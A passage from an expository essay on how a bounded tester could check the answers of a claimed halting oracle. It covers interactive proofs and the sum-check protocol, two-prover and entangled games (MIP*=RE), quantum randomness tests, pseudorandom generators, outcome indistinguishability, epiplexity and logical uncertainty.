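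Finney saw a problem with each obvious test. If the scientists ask a question they have already answered, a box with only somewhat more computing power than they have could answer it too. If they ask one they can't answer, they need a way to check the reply, and problems whose solutions are quick to check are NP problems. The aliens might have discovered that P equals NP and put a fast general method for NP problems in the box. Finney thought this would be surprising, but much easier to accept than a halting oracle. The only harder test he could think of that might distinguish the two was the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. But nobody could quickly confirm that the box's route was the shortest.

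Dai suggested that a tester choose a solution first and then build a random problem around it, and pointed to a way of doing this for the travelling salesman problem. Finney doubted that such problems would be hard enough. The routes in Dai's example followed fractal curves, and problems with such regular solutions might be easier than most. Cryptographers have less conspicuous ways to plant a solution, such as multiplying two secret 300-digit primes and asking for the factors. But a large quantum computer would pass that test, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer if it has enough time.

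Marchal was more pessimistic and argued in Dai's thread that nobody can test for an oracle at all, because the tests only measure how advanced the aliens' mathematics is. Even if the box solved and proved all the problems that the first 64 digits of Omega encode, people could conclude only that the aliens were very good at mathematics. Marchal was right that no record of correct answers can rule out a sufficiently large ordinary computer. But people might also want to know whether a particular answer is correct, and a weak tester can find out far more about that than Finney or Marchal suggested.

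### P versus NP today

A proof that P differs from NP would make Finney's imagined method less plausible, but nobody has published one. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in a blog post, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), that he believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, is more hopeful. Basu and Sabin (2026) quote him in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* as feeling that a proof "is not far".

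Mathematicians now have a proof of a related statement, which researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent, a number found by multiplying and adding the entries of a square table in a certain way. The statement is that as the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate its permanent grows faster than any polynomial. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day in November.

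Neither answer to the P versus NP question would fully settle Finney's worry. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP even if the only general method were too slow to use. P could also differ from NP while some programs still worked well enough on the problems people care about. Or the aliens might have no clever method, just far more hardware.

### Checking one answer at a time

Suppose the box answers that a program never stops. If the scientists run the program and it stops, the box was wrong, but they can never confirm the answer by waiting.

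If the box answers that the program does stop, the scientists can run it to check, but they don't know how long to wait. To find out, they write a second program that runs the first one for 1,000 steps, stops if the first has stopped by then, and otherwise loops forever. They ask the box whether the second program stops, which is the same as asking whether the first stops within 1,000 steps. If the answer is no, they double the limit and ask again. For a program that stops after a billion steps, they need 21 questions, which takes less than a day. Once the answer is yes, they can run the original program up to that limit in a few seconds. If it stops, the box's original answer was right, and if it doesn't, the box has made a mistake.

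This becomes infeasible for slow programs. If a program runs for 2^200 steps, the scientists can find a limit in about eight days of questions, but running the program at a trillion steps a second would take about 5 × 10^40 years.

The scientists also have no sure way to catch a box that wrongly answers "stops" about a program that runs for ever. Whatever time limit they ask about, the box can truthfully answer that the program doesn't stop within it. After a thousand such answers the scientists would be suspicious, but they still couldn't rule out that the program stops later.

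To confirm that a program never stops, they can sometimes use the box to find a proof. They write a second program that searches for such a proof from the standard axioms of set theory. If the box answers that the search succeeds, they can find a limit on the proof's length by doubling as before, and then extract the proof one bit at a time by asking whether any proof within that length begins with 0, then whether any begins with 00, and so on. They can then check the proof without trusting the box, although they do have to trust the axioms.

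This can't work for every program that runs for ever. If each of them had a proof that it never stops, an ordinary computer could run any program while searching for such a proof. One of the two would always finish, so the computer would solve the halting problem. Finney's worry also applies, since looking for a proof up to a given length is an NP problem.

### Questioning the box

In the 1980s computer scientists found that a tester can learn much more by asking a series of unpredictable questions. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that may have unlimited power but may also lie.

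For example, suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person puts both balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and brings them out again. The friend then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would have less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. If the friend is right 20 times in a row, the colour-blind person can therefore be almost certain that the balls are different colours.

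Fortnow, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed a more powerful method, now called the sum-check protocol, around 1990. A tester can use it to check how many solutions a problem has. Counting solutions seems harder than finding one, and nobody knows how to turn a fast solver for NP problems into a fast way of counting solutions exactly.

Consider the logical formula "(x or y) and (not-y or z)", in which each letter can be true or false. To turn this into arithmetic, write 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The formula is then

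g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + yz)

The value of g is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. If we add up g for all eight combinations of 0s and 1s, we get the number of combinations that make the formula true, which is 4. A person can do this by hand for three letters, but with 100 letters there are 2^100 combinations.

The tester can check the total without going through all the combinations:

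1. The box gives the total, and also a polynomial in X that is supposed to be the sum of g(X, y, z) over the four combinations of y and z. The tester checks that the polynomial's values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the total.
2. The tester picks a random number, puts it into the polynomial in place of X, and notes the result. The box now has to justify this result with a polynomial in Y, which is supposed to be the sum over z alone, with the random number in place of x. The tester again checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up correctly.
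3. They do the same for the last letter. Every letter now has a random number in place of it, so the tester can calculate g once, directly, and compare.

Suppose the tester's random numbers are 2, 5 and 3. The table compares a box that gives the correct total with one that gives a total of 5 and tries to make its later answers fit:

| | Box with the correct total, 4 | Box with a false total, 5 |
|---|---|---|
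| First polynomial | 1 + 2X | 1 + 3X |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Value at 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Second polynomial | 4 − 4Y + Y² | 4 − 2Y + Y² |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Value at 5 | 9 | 19 |
| Third polynomial | 12 − 15Z | 12 − 5Z |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 12 − 3 = 9 | 12 + 7 = 19 |
| Value at 3 | −33 | −3 |
| Tester's own value of g(2, 5, 3) | −33 | −33 |

The second box passes every check until the last one. The values of the true first polynomial add up to 4, so the box has to give a false polynomial to support its false total. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false line 1 + 3X almost certainly disagrees with the true line 1 + 2X at a random number. The box then has to support another false value, and the same thing happens in the next round. It could pass the last check only if a false polynomial agreed with the true one at one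 of the random numbers.

In the real protocol, the tester keeps only the remainders after dividing by some prime, and picks the random numbers from the possible remainders. Two different polynomials of degree d agree for at most d of these numbers. In the example the degrees are 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 4, so with the prime 101 the chance that a false total escapes detection is at most 4 in 101. A large enough prime makes this chance negligible.

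A halting oracle can serve as the prover even though it gives only yes-or-no answers. The tester writes a program that computes the required polynomial and halts exactly when a particular bit of it is 1, then asks the oracle whether the program halts. For a formula with 100 variables, polynomials of degree at most 3 and a prime slightly above 2^100, the tester needs about 40,000 questions. At one question an hour, this takes about four and a half years. An ordinary computer checking a trillion combinations of truth values a second would take about 40 billion years.

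The protocol also works for Finney's travelling salesman. The tester can turn "this route is shorter than the box's route" into a formula and ask the box how many routes make it true. If the box answers zero, the protocol can confirm that answer, so the salesmen would know they had the best route.

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. One example is determining who wins from a given position in the board game Hex, on boards of any size. Computer scientists write the result as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs and PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve within that memory limit.

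The equals sign means that a single prover can't help an efficient tester check any harder problems. A computer with that much memory could go through every possible conversation and find the replies most likely to convince the tester. So even a true halting oracle can't use this method to convince such a tester of all its correct answers about halting. Finney was looking for a test that an NP solver would fail, and sum-check is probably one. But the aliens could pass it using an ordinary computer with plenty of memory and a very long time to run.

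### Questioning two boxes

A tester with two boxes can do more, as long as the boxes can't communicate during the test. The tester can ask them related questions and compare the answers, as a detective does with two suspects in separate rooms. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed in the early 1990s that an efficient tester can use two such boxes to check claims about any problem in a class called NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are too long for the tester to read. The tester can also check which side wins from a chess position on a huge board, even though finding the winner takes exponential time.

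Two boxes might also share entangled particles. Measurements on these particles can be more strongly correlated than any prearranged plan would allow, although they can't be used to send a message. Suppose a referee gives each of two players a random bit, and each replies with a bit without communicating with the other. If both receive a 1, they win by giving different replies; otherwise, they win by giving the same reply. They can win at most 75 per cent of the time without entanglement and about 85 per cent with it.

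Entanglement can help the tester as well as dishonest boxes. A tester can design questions that the boxes can't answer well unless they share a particular entangled state, and can then get them to use that state for a much larger computation. *MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach to prove that an efficient procedure can turn any program into a game for two entangled boxes. The boxes can win with probability 1 if the program stops, but they win less than half the time if it never stops, whatever they do. If the boxes win 20 games in a row, the tester therefore has excellent evidence that the program stops, because the chance of this would otherwise be less than one in a million.

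Lin (2025), in *MIPco = coRE*, explains that the proof relies on compressing games. Compression greatly shortens the time the referee needs to run a game, while preserving the gap between winning every time and winning less than half the time. Roughly, the referee first runs the program for n steps. If the program has stopped, the players win. Otherwise they play a compressed version of the same game, in which the referee would have run the program for 2^n steps. If n starts at 10, the next levels cover 1,024 steps and then 2^1,024. If the program ever stops, one of these levels will cover enough steps for it to do so, and the players can win. The referee's work depends on the length of the program, not on how long it runs, but the players need more entanglement for programs that run longer.

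The tester would no longer have to run the program from the earlier example, which takes 2^200 steps. But the tester would have to trust that the boxes weren't communicating and that they obeyed quantum mechanics. The tester could prevent communication by keeping the boxes too far apart for light to travel between them in time. Assuming that the boxes obey quantum mechanics is awkward in Dai's story, where the aliens say that human physicists are wrong about some of the fundamental laws.

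The same method can't prove that a program never stops. Ji and colleagues point out that an ordinary computer can search through the possible strategies for any such game, and will eventually find a good one if it exists. Suppose every program had a game that two entangled players could win if the program runs forever, but not if it stops. An ordinary computer could then run the program while searching for a winning strategy in its game. Either the program would stop or the search would succeed, so the computer would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

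This argument depends on the usual description of entanglement, in which each player has a separate part of the shared system. In a more general description, both players act on a single system, but the order of their measurements makes no difference. Lin proved that the situation is reversed under this description. The players can convince an efficient tester that a program never stops, but they can't do the same for every program that does stop.

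Physicists don't know whether they ever need the more general description of nature. Ji and colleagues found a game that players could always win under that description but would win less than half the time under the usual one. An experimenter could in principle use the game to find out, but Lin notes that the sets of questions and answers have a size of about 10^20, which makes the experiment impractical.

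If two boxes won the game for a program, this would also show only that the program stops, not that the boxes were halting oracles. If a program stops, running it for long enough on an ordinary computer will show this, so two enormous ordinary computers with enough entanglement could win just as often as the aliens' boxes. The games can therefore confirm answers that a tester could never work out alone, but they don't show that an uncomputable process produced those answers.

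### Looking for uncomputability in quantum randomness

Some researchers have looked for uncomputability in a source that already exists. Quantum measurements, such as detecting a photon at one of two detectors, appear to be random, and an endless series of fair coin flips is almost certain to be uncomputable. Abbott, Calude and colleagues (2018) argue in *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* that an endless sequence from some quantum devices is certain, rather than almost certain, to be uncomputable if a few physical assumptions hold.

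A random bit isn't the answer to a question, so nobody can check random bits for correctness one at a time. *How Random Is Quantum Randomness?* (Calude, Dinneen and Dumitrescu, 2009) instead compares strings of quantum bits with strings from ordinary programs. Each string was 2^32 bits long, or about 4.3 billion. The quantum strings came from a commercial device called Quantis and a laboratory in Vienna, and the computable ones came from the mathematical software Mathematica and Maple and from the digits of π. Some of the differences were statistically significant. *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* (Calude, Dinneen and colleagues, 2010) presents finite tests of this kind as experimental evidence that quantum randomness is uncomputable.

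The main tests involved prime numbers. To test whether a number n is prime, a computer can pick a random smaller number and check whether it satisfies a certain equation. Every choice satisfies the equation if n is prime, but at least half fail if it is not, so a single failure shows that n is not prime. For example, when n is 15, every choice from 1 to 14 fails except 1 and 14. In 1978 Gregory Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved that this test never makes a mistake if the choices come from a long enough string that no program can compress. Long strings generated by a program from a short starting value are highly compressible, so the researchers hoped that quantum bits would do better.

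Abbott and colleagues used 80 strings of 2^26 (about 67 million) bits from each of six sources: a quantum device built around a superconducting circuit, the digits of π, and four standard random-number programs. They ran four versions of the prime test, three of them on the 246,683 Carmichael numbers with up to 16 digits. Carmichael numbers are non-primes that are unusually easy to mistake for primes.

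In two versions of the test, the sources did not differ significantly. In the third, the quantum bits behaved differently, but the difference reversed direction when the researchers swapped all the 0s and 1s. Swapping the digits can't make an uncomputable sequence computable, so the likely cause was a slight bias in the quantum device towards one digit. In the fourth, the researchers looked for cases in which a whole batch of choices failed to identify a non-prime. Such failures are so rare that they could use only odd non-primes below 50. The quantum device differed from three of the programs, but the difference disappeared when the digits were swapped. The researchers reported no conclusive evidence of uncomputability.

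Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer (2021), in *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability in the output*, repeated the four tests with much more data. They used 100 strings of about 1.68 billion bits from each of two quantum sources and four programs, and more than eight million Carmichael numbers. They again found no differences that pointed to uncomputability.

One of the quantum sources was too slow to fill the strings, so the researchers took 100 pieces of 64,000 bits and repeated each piece more than 26,000 times. A short program could compress the resulting strings, yet two of the four tests found no significant difference between them and the others. Tests that miss so much repetition would probably also miss a subtler pattern, so the negative results provide little evidence about whether quantum bits are uncomputable.

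A clear positive result would not have settled the matter either. Abbott and colleagues imagine a device that outputs the binary digits of π, starting from the ten-billionth. Its output would look random to anyone who didn't know how it worked, and π passes all the standard statistical tests, but a short program can produce every digit. If quantum bits had clearly outperformed the bits from the programs, the researchers could have concluded only that their source differed from those particular programs, since some other program could still have printed the same bits.

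## Predictions judged only by tests that are feasible to run

Cryptographers design programs called pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string (the seed) into a much longer one that is meant to look random. A generator is secure if no feasible test can tell its output from coin tosses noticeably better than guessing would. Computer scientists have extended this standard to forecasts in general, which gives the most exact version of the detectability principle. Under this version, a forecast is acceptable if no feasible test can tell the real outcomes from outcomes drawn from the forecast.

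### A million bits from a 256-bit seed

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the usual definition of a secure generator. A test is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the seed, k. Its advantage is

|P(it accepts the generator's output) − P(it accepts coin tosses)|

and for a secure generator this has to shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on as the seed gets longer. One common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. For any particular seed length there is a test that works, which is to try every seed, but with 256 bits that is even further out of reach than the lost encryption key.

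Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, and its instructions take 1,000 bits. A program containing the instructions and the seed is 1,256 bits long. The universal prior therefore loses at most 1,256 bits on the whole string, by the regret bound, so it predicts nearly all of the million bits almost perfectly.

If the generator is secure, a feasible forecaster can hardly predict its output better than a coin flip would. Finzi and colleagues prove that even the best such forecaster has an expected loss of more than n − 2 − nε on n bits, where ε is the largest advantage that a feasible test can have. For a million bits and an ε of one in a trillion, this bound is about 999,998 bits.

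Suppose a feasible forecaster's loss on the generator's output was usually at least 20 bits lower than the coin's. The forecaster's probabilities for all the million-bit strings add up to 1, so at most one string in 2^20 can have at least 2^20 times the probability the coin gives it. A tester could therefore run the forecaster and answer "generator" whenever it beat the coin by at least 20 bits. The tester would usually recognise the generator and would mistake coin tosses for it at most about once in a million tries, so the generator would not be secure.

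Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that, conversely, anyone with a working test can turn it into a predictor. The argument starts with a million coin tosses and replaces them with the generator's bits, one at a time from the beginning. If the test accepts the finished string 10 percentage points more often than the original, some replacement must raise the acceptance rate by at least a ten-millionth. At that position, the test's result can be used to predict the generator's next bit slightly better than chance.

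The universal prior's forecast and the coin's forecast of 1/2 can both be called right. After about 300 bits, almost certainly only one seed still fits, so the next bit can be calculated from the data, and the universal prior's near-certainty about that bit is correct. The reasoner has enough data for this calculation but lacks the computing time. A forecast of 1/2 is right in the sense that nobody with the reasoner's resources could predict noticeably better or tell the bits from coin tosses.

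### Outcome indistinguishability

In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to forecasts about particular cases. They asked what it means to say, for example, that a patient has a 30 per cent chance of surviving for five years, when the patient will either survive or not and nobody can repeat the experiment.

They use the name "Nature" for whatever process produces the real outcomes. For each case i, Nature has a probability p*(i) of producing a 1, which may itself be 0 or 1. A predictor gives its own probability, p(i). A test A receives a randomly chosen case with an outcome attached, and accepts or rejects the pair. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable, for a given set of tests and a tolerance ε, if every test in the set satisfies

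|P(A accepts a case with its real outcome) − P(A accepts a case with an outcome drawn from p)| ≤ ε

Dwork and colleagues describe a Nature without chance, in which half of the cases are certain to produce a 1 and the other half a 0, but no feasible observer can sort them much better than by guessing. A predictor that gives every case a probability of 1/2 passes every feasible test, because none of them can distinguish the real outcomes from coin tosses, even though each forecast is off by 1/2.

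This standard avoids the logical trouble with Goertzel's equation because it covers only forecasts of outcomes that someone will see. It assigns no probability to a claim such as "these outcomes are uncomputable", so it can't assign the wrong probabilities to two such claims. But a predictor that passes may still be far from the truth. Dwork and colleagues point out that people could learn an incorrect model of Nature in this way and be unable to find the mistake by any efficient inspection.

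### Correcting a predictor until it passes

Suppose each test is a circuit of at most s logic gates. Dwork and colleagues prove that some predictor with about s/ε² gates, up to a constant factor, passes all the tests. This holds however complex Nature is. Their proof describes a way to build the predictor:

1. Start by forecasting 1/2 for every case.
2. Look for a test whose acceptance rate is more than ε higher or lower on the real outcomes than on outcomes drawn from the predictor. If there isn't one, stop.
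3. Otherwise, let Δ be the rate on real outcomes minus the rate on drawn ones. Add Δ/2 × [A(i, 1) − A(i, 0)] to the forecast for each case i, where A is 1 if the test accepts and 0 if it rejects. Replace any forecast below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1, then return to step 2.

The term in square brackets is 1 if the test accepts the case only with a 1 attached, −1 if it accepts the case only with a 0 attached, and 0 if the outcome makes no difference. The correction therefore changes only forecasts that affect the test, and moves them in the direction that reduces the discrepancy.

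To show that the procedure ends, Dwork and colleagues track the average squared difference between p(i) and p*(i). A correction reduces it by at least

Δ² − Δ²/4 = 3Δ²/4

where Δ² is the gain from moving in the right direction and Δ²/4 is the most that overshooting can cost. If every forecast starts at 1/2, the average squared difference starts at no more than 1/4. Since it can't fall below zero, there can be at most (1/4) / (3ε²/4) = 1/(3ε²) corrections. For ε = 0.05, each correction removes at least 0.001875, so there are at most 133 of them. Each adds two copies of a test and some arithmetic, which Dwork and colleagues assume takes no more than s gates. The finished predictor then has about 400 times as many gates as a single test.

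Because the theorem puts no limit on Nature's complexity, it also covers the answers of a halting oracle. Let the cases be programs of some fixed length, with the outcome 1 if a program stops. Suppose half of them stop within 1,000 steps, a tenth stop later, and the rest never stop. One test accepts if the program stops within 1,000 steps and the attached outcome is "stops". Another accepts if the program is still running after 1,000 steps and the attached outcome is "stops". With ε = 0.05, the procedure goes as follows:

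| | Programs that stop within 1,000 steps | Programs still running after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Real proportion that stop | 100% | 20% |
| Starting forecast | 50% | 50% |
| Δ at the start | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Forecast after one correction | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| Corrections needed | 6 | 4 |
| Final forecast | 91% | 29% |

A smaller tolerance would bring the final forecasts closer to 100 and 20 per cent, and a test that ran programs for a million steps would force the predictor to separate some of the slower ones. For programs that none of the tests can sort, the forecast stays somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent, even though each program either stops or doesn't.

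Step 2 requires real outcomes to compare with the forecasts, and in this example they might have to come from the aliens' box. A fraudulent box could draw its answers from the finished predictor, and the tests would accept them almost as often as a true oracle's.

But these tests use one randomly chosen program at a time. A tester who looks at m cases together may have up to m times the advantage. To keep the advantage over 1,000 cases below 5 per cent, the predictor needs a tolerance of 0.00005, which could take 133 million corrections. A tester who chooses the questions could do better still, for example by asking about a slow program and then about a second program that runs the first and stops when it does. The correct answer is always the same for both programs. A box that drew each answer independently from the 29 per cent forecast would give contradictory answers about 41 per cent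 of the time.

### How much the tester may see

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that forecasts five-year survival. They define four levels of access, which differ in what the board sees besides the patients' files and outcomes:

| Level | What else the board sees | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | About s/ε² |
| Sample access | The forecast for each patient in the files | About s/ε² |
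| Oracle access | Forecasts for up to q patients of its choice, real or invented | At most s × q^(c/ε²) |
| Code access | The program itself | At most d^(2^(c/ε²)) |

Here c is a constant and d is the number of bits in a patient's file. The last row applies to tests whose size is a fixed polynomial in the lengths of the file and the program.

Seeing the forecasts lets the board catch more errors and takes little extra computation. Suppose each patient's survival depends on a fair coin, and the program assigns each patient a fixed forecast of 0 or 1 with no pattern. A board with no access would find nothing wrong, because about half of the patients survive in both sets of files. A board with sample access would notice that about half of the patients survived whether their forecast was 0 or 1. To pass at this level, a predictor has to be roughly calibrated. Among the patients to whom it gives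 70 per cent, about 70 per cent should survive, including within groups that a small test can pick out.

Oracle access requires a far larger predictor because the tests consult the predictor itself. Each correction uses two copies of a test, and each copy needs q copies of the current predictor. The new predictor also contains one more copy of the current one, so each correction multiplies its size by about 2q + 1. If the board may ask ten questions and ε is 0.05, the size is multiplied by about 21 up to 133 times, for a total factor of up to about 10^176.

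That is only an upper limit, but Dwork and colleagues give strong evidence that a large amount of computation is unavoidable. They assume that counting cliques of k people (groups who all know each other) among d people takes at least d^(αk) time, for some constant α above zero. They then construct a Nature and a set of tests that each take about d³ steps and make about d queries. No predictor substantially faster than d^(αk) passes these tests with a tolerance of 1/(100k). So as k rises, the predictor may need far more time than any of the tests.

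The tests can be so quick because they use the predictor's own answers. The cases come in levels of increasing difficulty. A test can check the predictor's answers to the easiest problems directly. To check a harder answer, another test breaks the problem into easier ones and uses the predictor's answers to those. If the predictor has passed the earlier test, most of these answers are right, and the test can correct for the few that aren't. At the top level, a quick test can check answers that it could not compute without the predictor, and the predictor has to solve the problem to pass.

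The differences a reasoner can detect therefore depend on its access to the program as well as its resources. Two boards with the same computers and files may reach different verdicts if only one can query the program. Dwork and colleagues conclude that people who audit risk-prediction software should be able to query it, not just see its past forecasts.

### When efficient universal prediction is possible

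The universal prior can learn any computable pattern, given enough data. A feasible counterpart would have to learn any pattern that a fast program produces. No such predictor can exist if there are secure pseudorandom generators, which are fast programs whose output no feasible predictor can learn. Impagliazzo and Levin, in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (1990), found that such generators are the only kind of obstacle.

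Their result is that secure generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist. A function is one-way if it is quick to compute but no feasible method has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that gives a typical output. Multiplying two large primes is probably an example.

*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) formally defines what Impagliazzo and Levin called universal extrapolation. Suppose a fast program uses some random bits r to produce data. An extrapolator is given the data but not r, and has to return bits r′ that could have produced it. It must choose r′ at random among the possibilities so that the pair (r′, data) has almost the same distribution as (r, data).

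Anyone with an extrapolator can predict by running the program on r′, the string the extrapolator returns, and seeing what the program outputs next. If eight equally likely strings of random bits fit the data, and six of them lead to a 1, the extrapolator returns one of those six about 75 per cent of the time, which matches the correct probability of a 1. The fast program could use its random bits to choose another program and run it for a limited time. The extrapolator would then return a random program that fits the data, with shorter ones more likely, as in Solomonoff's theory.

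If one-way functions exist, the data might be the output of one, and no feasible extrapolator could find an input that produced it. If they don't exist, an extrapolator can work backwards from the data to the random bits that could have produced it, and Impagliazzo and Levin showed how to sample those bits fairly. So efficient universal prediction is possible if and only if one-way functions don't exist, which would also make most cryptography impossible. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP.

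More recent work connects prediction to compression. The time-bounded complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given time limit. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) shows that universal extrapolation is infeasible if and only if every efficient method of calculating this length fails on a noticeable fraction of strings. In *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) construct strong learning algorithms, assuming that no one-way functions exist. "Pessiland" is Impagliazzo's name for a world where hard problems are common but cryptography doesn't work.

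In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima go further under the stronger assumption that an efficient algorithm can approximate the time-bounded complexity of any string. They construct a predictor for the output of any unknown program that uses random bits and runs for up to t steps. The predictor runs in time polynomial in t.

This efficient version of Solomonoff's method may need much more data than the original. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) compare the two in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*. Let s be the length of the unknown program, ε the allowed error in a forecast, and δ the fraction of forecasts that may exceed that error. For single bits, ignoring constants and logarithms, the original method needs about s/(ε²δ) observations and the known efficient one needs about s/(ε⁶δ⁵). For a 1,000-bit program with ε and δ both 0.1,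 that is a million observations for the original and 100 trillion for the efficient version. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

They also note that secure cryptography would rule out considerably weaker kinds of general-purpose learning. The practical success of machine learning is consistent with this, since no one has shown that practical systems can learn every pattern a small circuit can produce.

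### Structure and noise for a bounded observer

The standard measures of information ignore the observer's computing time. Shannon entropy, the smallest expected log loss that any forecaster could achieve, is at most 256 bits for the million-bit string, because the seed determines the whole string. But to an observer limited to feasible computations, the string looks like a million random bits.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes computing time into account. Consider all the forecasting programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

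length of the program + its expected log loss on the data

The data's *epiplexity* is the length of this program, and its *time-bounded entropy* is the program's expected loss. Epiplexity is meant to measure the structure that an observer with that much time can learn, and time-bounded entropy is meant to measure what still looks random to that observer.

| Source of n bits | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
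|---|---|---|
| 0101… or 1010…, with equal probability | A small constant | A small constant |
| Coin tosses | A small constant | n |
| Secure generator with a random seed | About a small constant | About n |

The last two rows are nearly the same, as we would expect from the detectability principle. With enough time to try every seed, the observer could use a much better program for the generator, and the total would fall from about a million bits to little more than 1,256.

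A bounded observer may also need a longer program than the one that produced the data. In Conway's Game of Life, a few short rules determine how a grid of cells changes, and moving shapes such as gliders emerge. An observer with unlimited time can apply the rules, but one with less time might do better by learning the shapes and how they interact, which takes a longer description. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity for real data by training neural networks and measuring how their losses fall. They have proved much less about how large it can get, only that it grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data for some sources, if one-way functions exist.

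### Who chooses the tests

One objection to outcome indistinguishability is that a predictor passes or fails only relative to a chosen set of tests. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) describes how much this choice matters. If the set contains every possible test, the largest advantage equals the average absolute difference between the predicted probability p(i) and the true probability p*(i), so a predictor passes only if it is close to the truth. But if every test ignores half of the cases, the predictor can forecast anything for them.

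Hu and colleagues see this flexibility as useful. A system that detects obstructions on the road might have an error rate of 1 per cent and make all its errors on parked vehicles. Someone who cares more about vehicles than leaves can choose tests that catch these errors, and may need less data than they would to reduce every kind of error. Dwork and colleagues showed that the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. With ε = 0.05, a million tests and a 5 per cent chance of failure, their formula gives about three million cases, ignoring constants.

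If a bounded reasoner chooses every test it has the resources to run, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can also run a predictor that passes them all, because the predictor in the theorem is larger than the tests it passes. At ε = 0.05, a reasoner that can run circuits of up to s gates can be sure of running a suitable predictor only if the tests have at most about s/400 gates.

### Opponents with more computing power

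A reasoner who bets on a forecast that passes every feasible test can still lose money. Suppose the reasoner will buy or sell, for 50p, a ticket that pays £1 if a pseudorandom generator's next bit is 1. An opponent with enough computing power to find the generator's seed would buy before every 1 and sell before every 0, winning 50p each time, or £500,000 over a million bits.

Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, show that a predictor can pass tests much larger than itself, though not every possible test. For any yes-or-no function, however complex, there is some size s and a predictor of that size such that no test of up to s^100 gates has an advantage of more than 1/10.

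We can see why by letting the tests in the correction procedure grow along with the predictor. With ε = 0.1 there can be at most 33 corrections, so at some stage even tests far larger than the current predictor lead to no correction. However, the size at which this happens depends on the function, so the reasoner can't choose it in advance. For cases of n bits, Dwork and Tankala's limit on the size is about n^(10^300), which is polynomial but far too large for any possible computer.

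The reasoner can also learn from its opponent. "The next bit will be the one my opponent bets on" is a short rule that anyone can check quickly. Once the bets are part of the data, a forecast of 1/2 no longer passes every feasible test. A reasoner that initially gives this rule a probability of one in a million will be almost certain of it after losing 30 bets, for a total loss of £15. If it has to name its price before it sees each bet, it can't copy the opponent, but it can stop trading.

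### When someone reveals the seed

Suppose the reasoner has seen the million bits and found no pattern in them, and somebody then publishes a 256-bit string and claims that it is the seed. The reasoner can quickly run the generator on that string and compare the output with the million bits. If they match, coin tosses are no longer a credible explanation, because at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings come from any seed. The source has produced no new bits, but the reasoner can now distinguish the generator from coin tosses, which no feasible test could do before the string was published.

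The order in which information arrives therefore matters to a bounded reasoner, as Finzi and colleagues emphasise. A reasoner that knows the generator and sees the seed first loses 256 bits on the seed and nothing on the million bits of output. If it sees the output first, it loses about a million bits on the output and up to 256 more on the seed. In Shannon's theory, the expected total is the same in either order.

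Revealing a program can have a similar effect. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) discusses simulated market prices, from which an investor might learn much about how crises develop. If the investor gets the simulator's code, the structural information left to learn can fall sharply. By contrast, a secure generator's code can be public from the start, as long as the seed stays secret.

A reasoner can benefit from such a revelation only if it keeps the generator among its hypotheses, even while it forecasts every bit at 1/2. If it had given the generator a probability of one in a million, a matching seed would make it almost certain that the bits came from the generator. If it had given the generator zero probability because it couldn't tell the generator's bits from random ones, it would have to attribute the match to chance.

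## How bounded reasoners assign probabilities to statements they cannot settle

Someone who has a generator's code and seed but hasn't run the program has all the information that determines the next bit, without knowing what the bit is. Standard probability theory gives them no usable probability for it. If A implies B, the theory makes B at least as probable as A. The bit's true value follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the theory makes it at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, even though the person can't yet tell which value is true. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950, and it is now called logical uncertainty. More thinking would settle the value of the bit, but for some other statements, such as some claims that a program never halts, no proof exists either way, and a reasoner may still want a probability.

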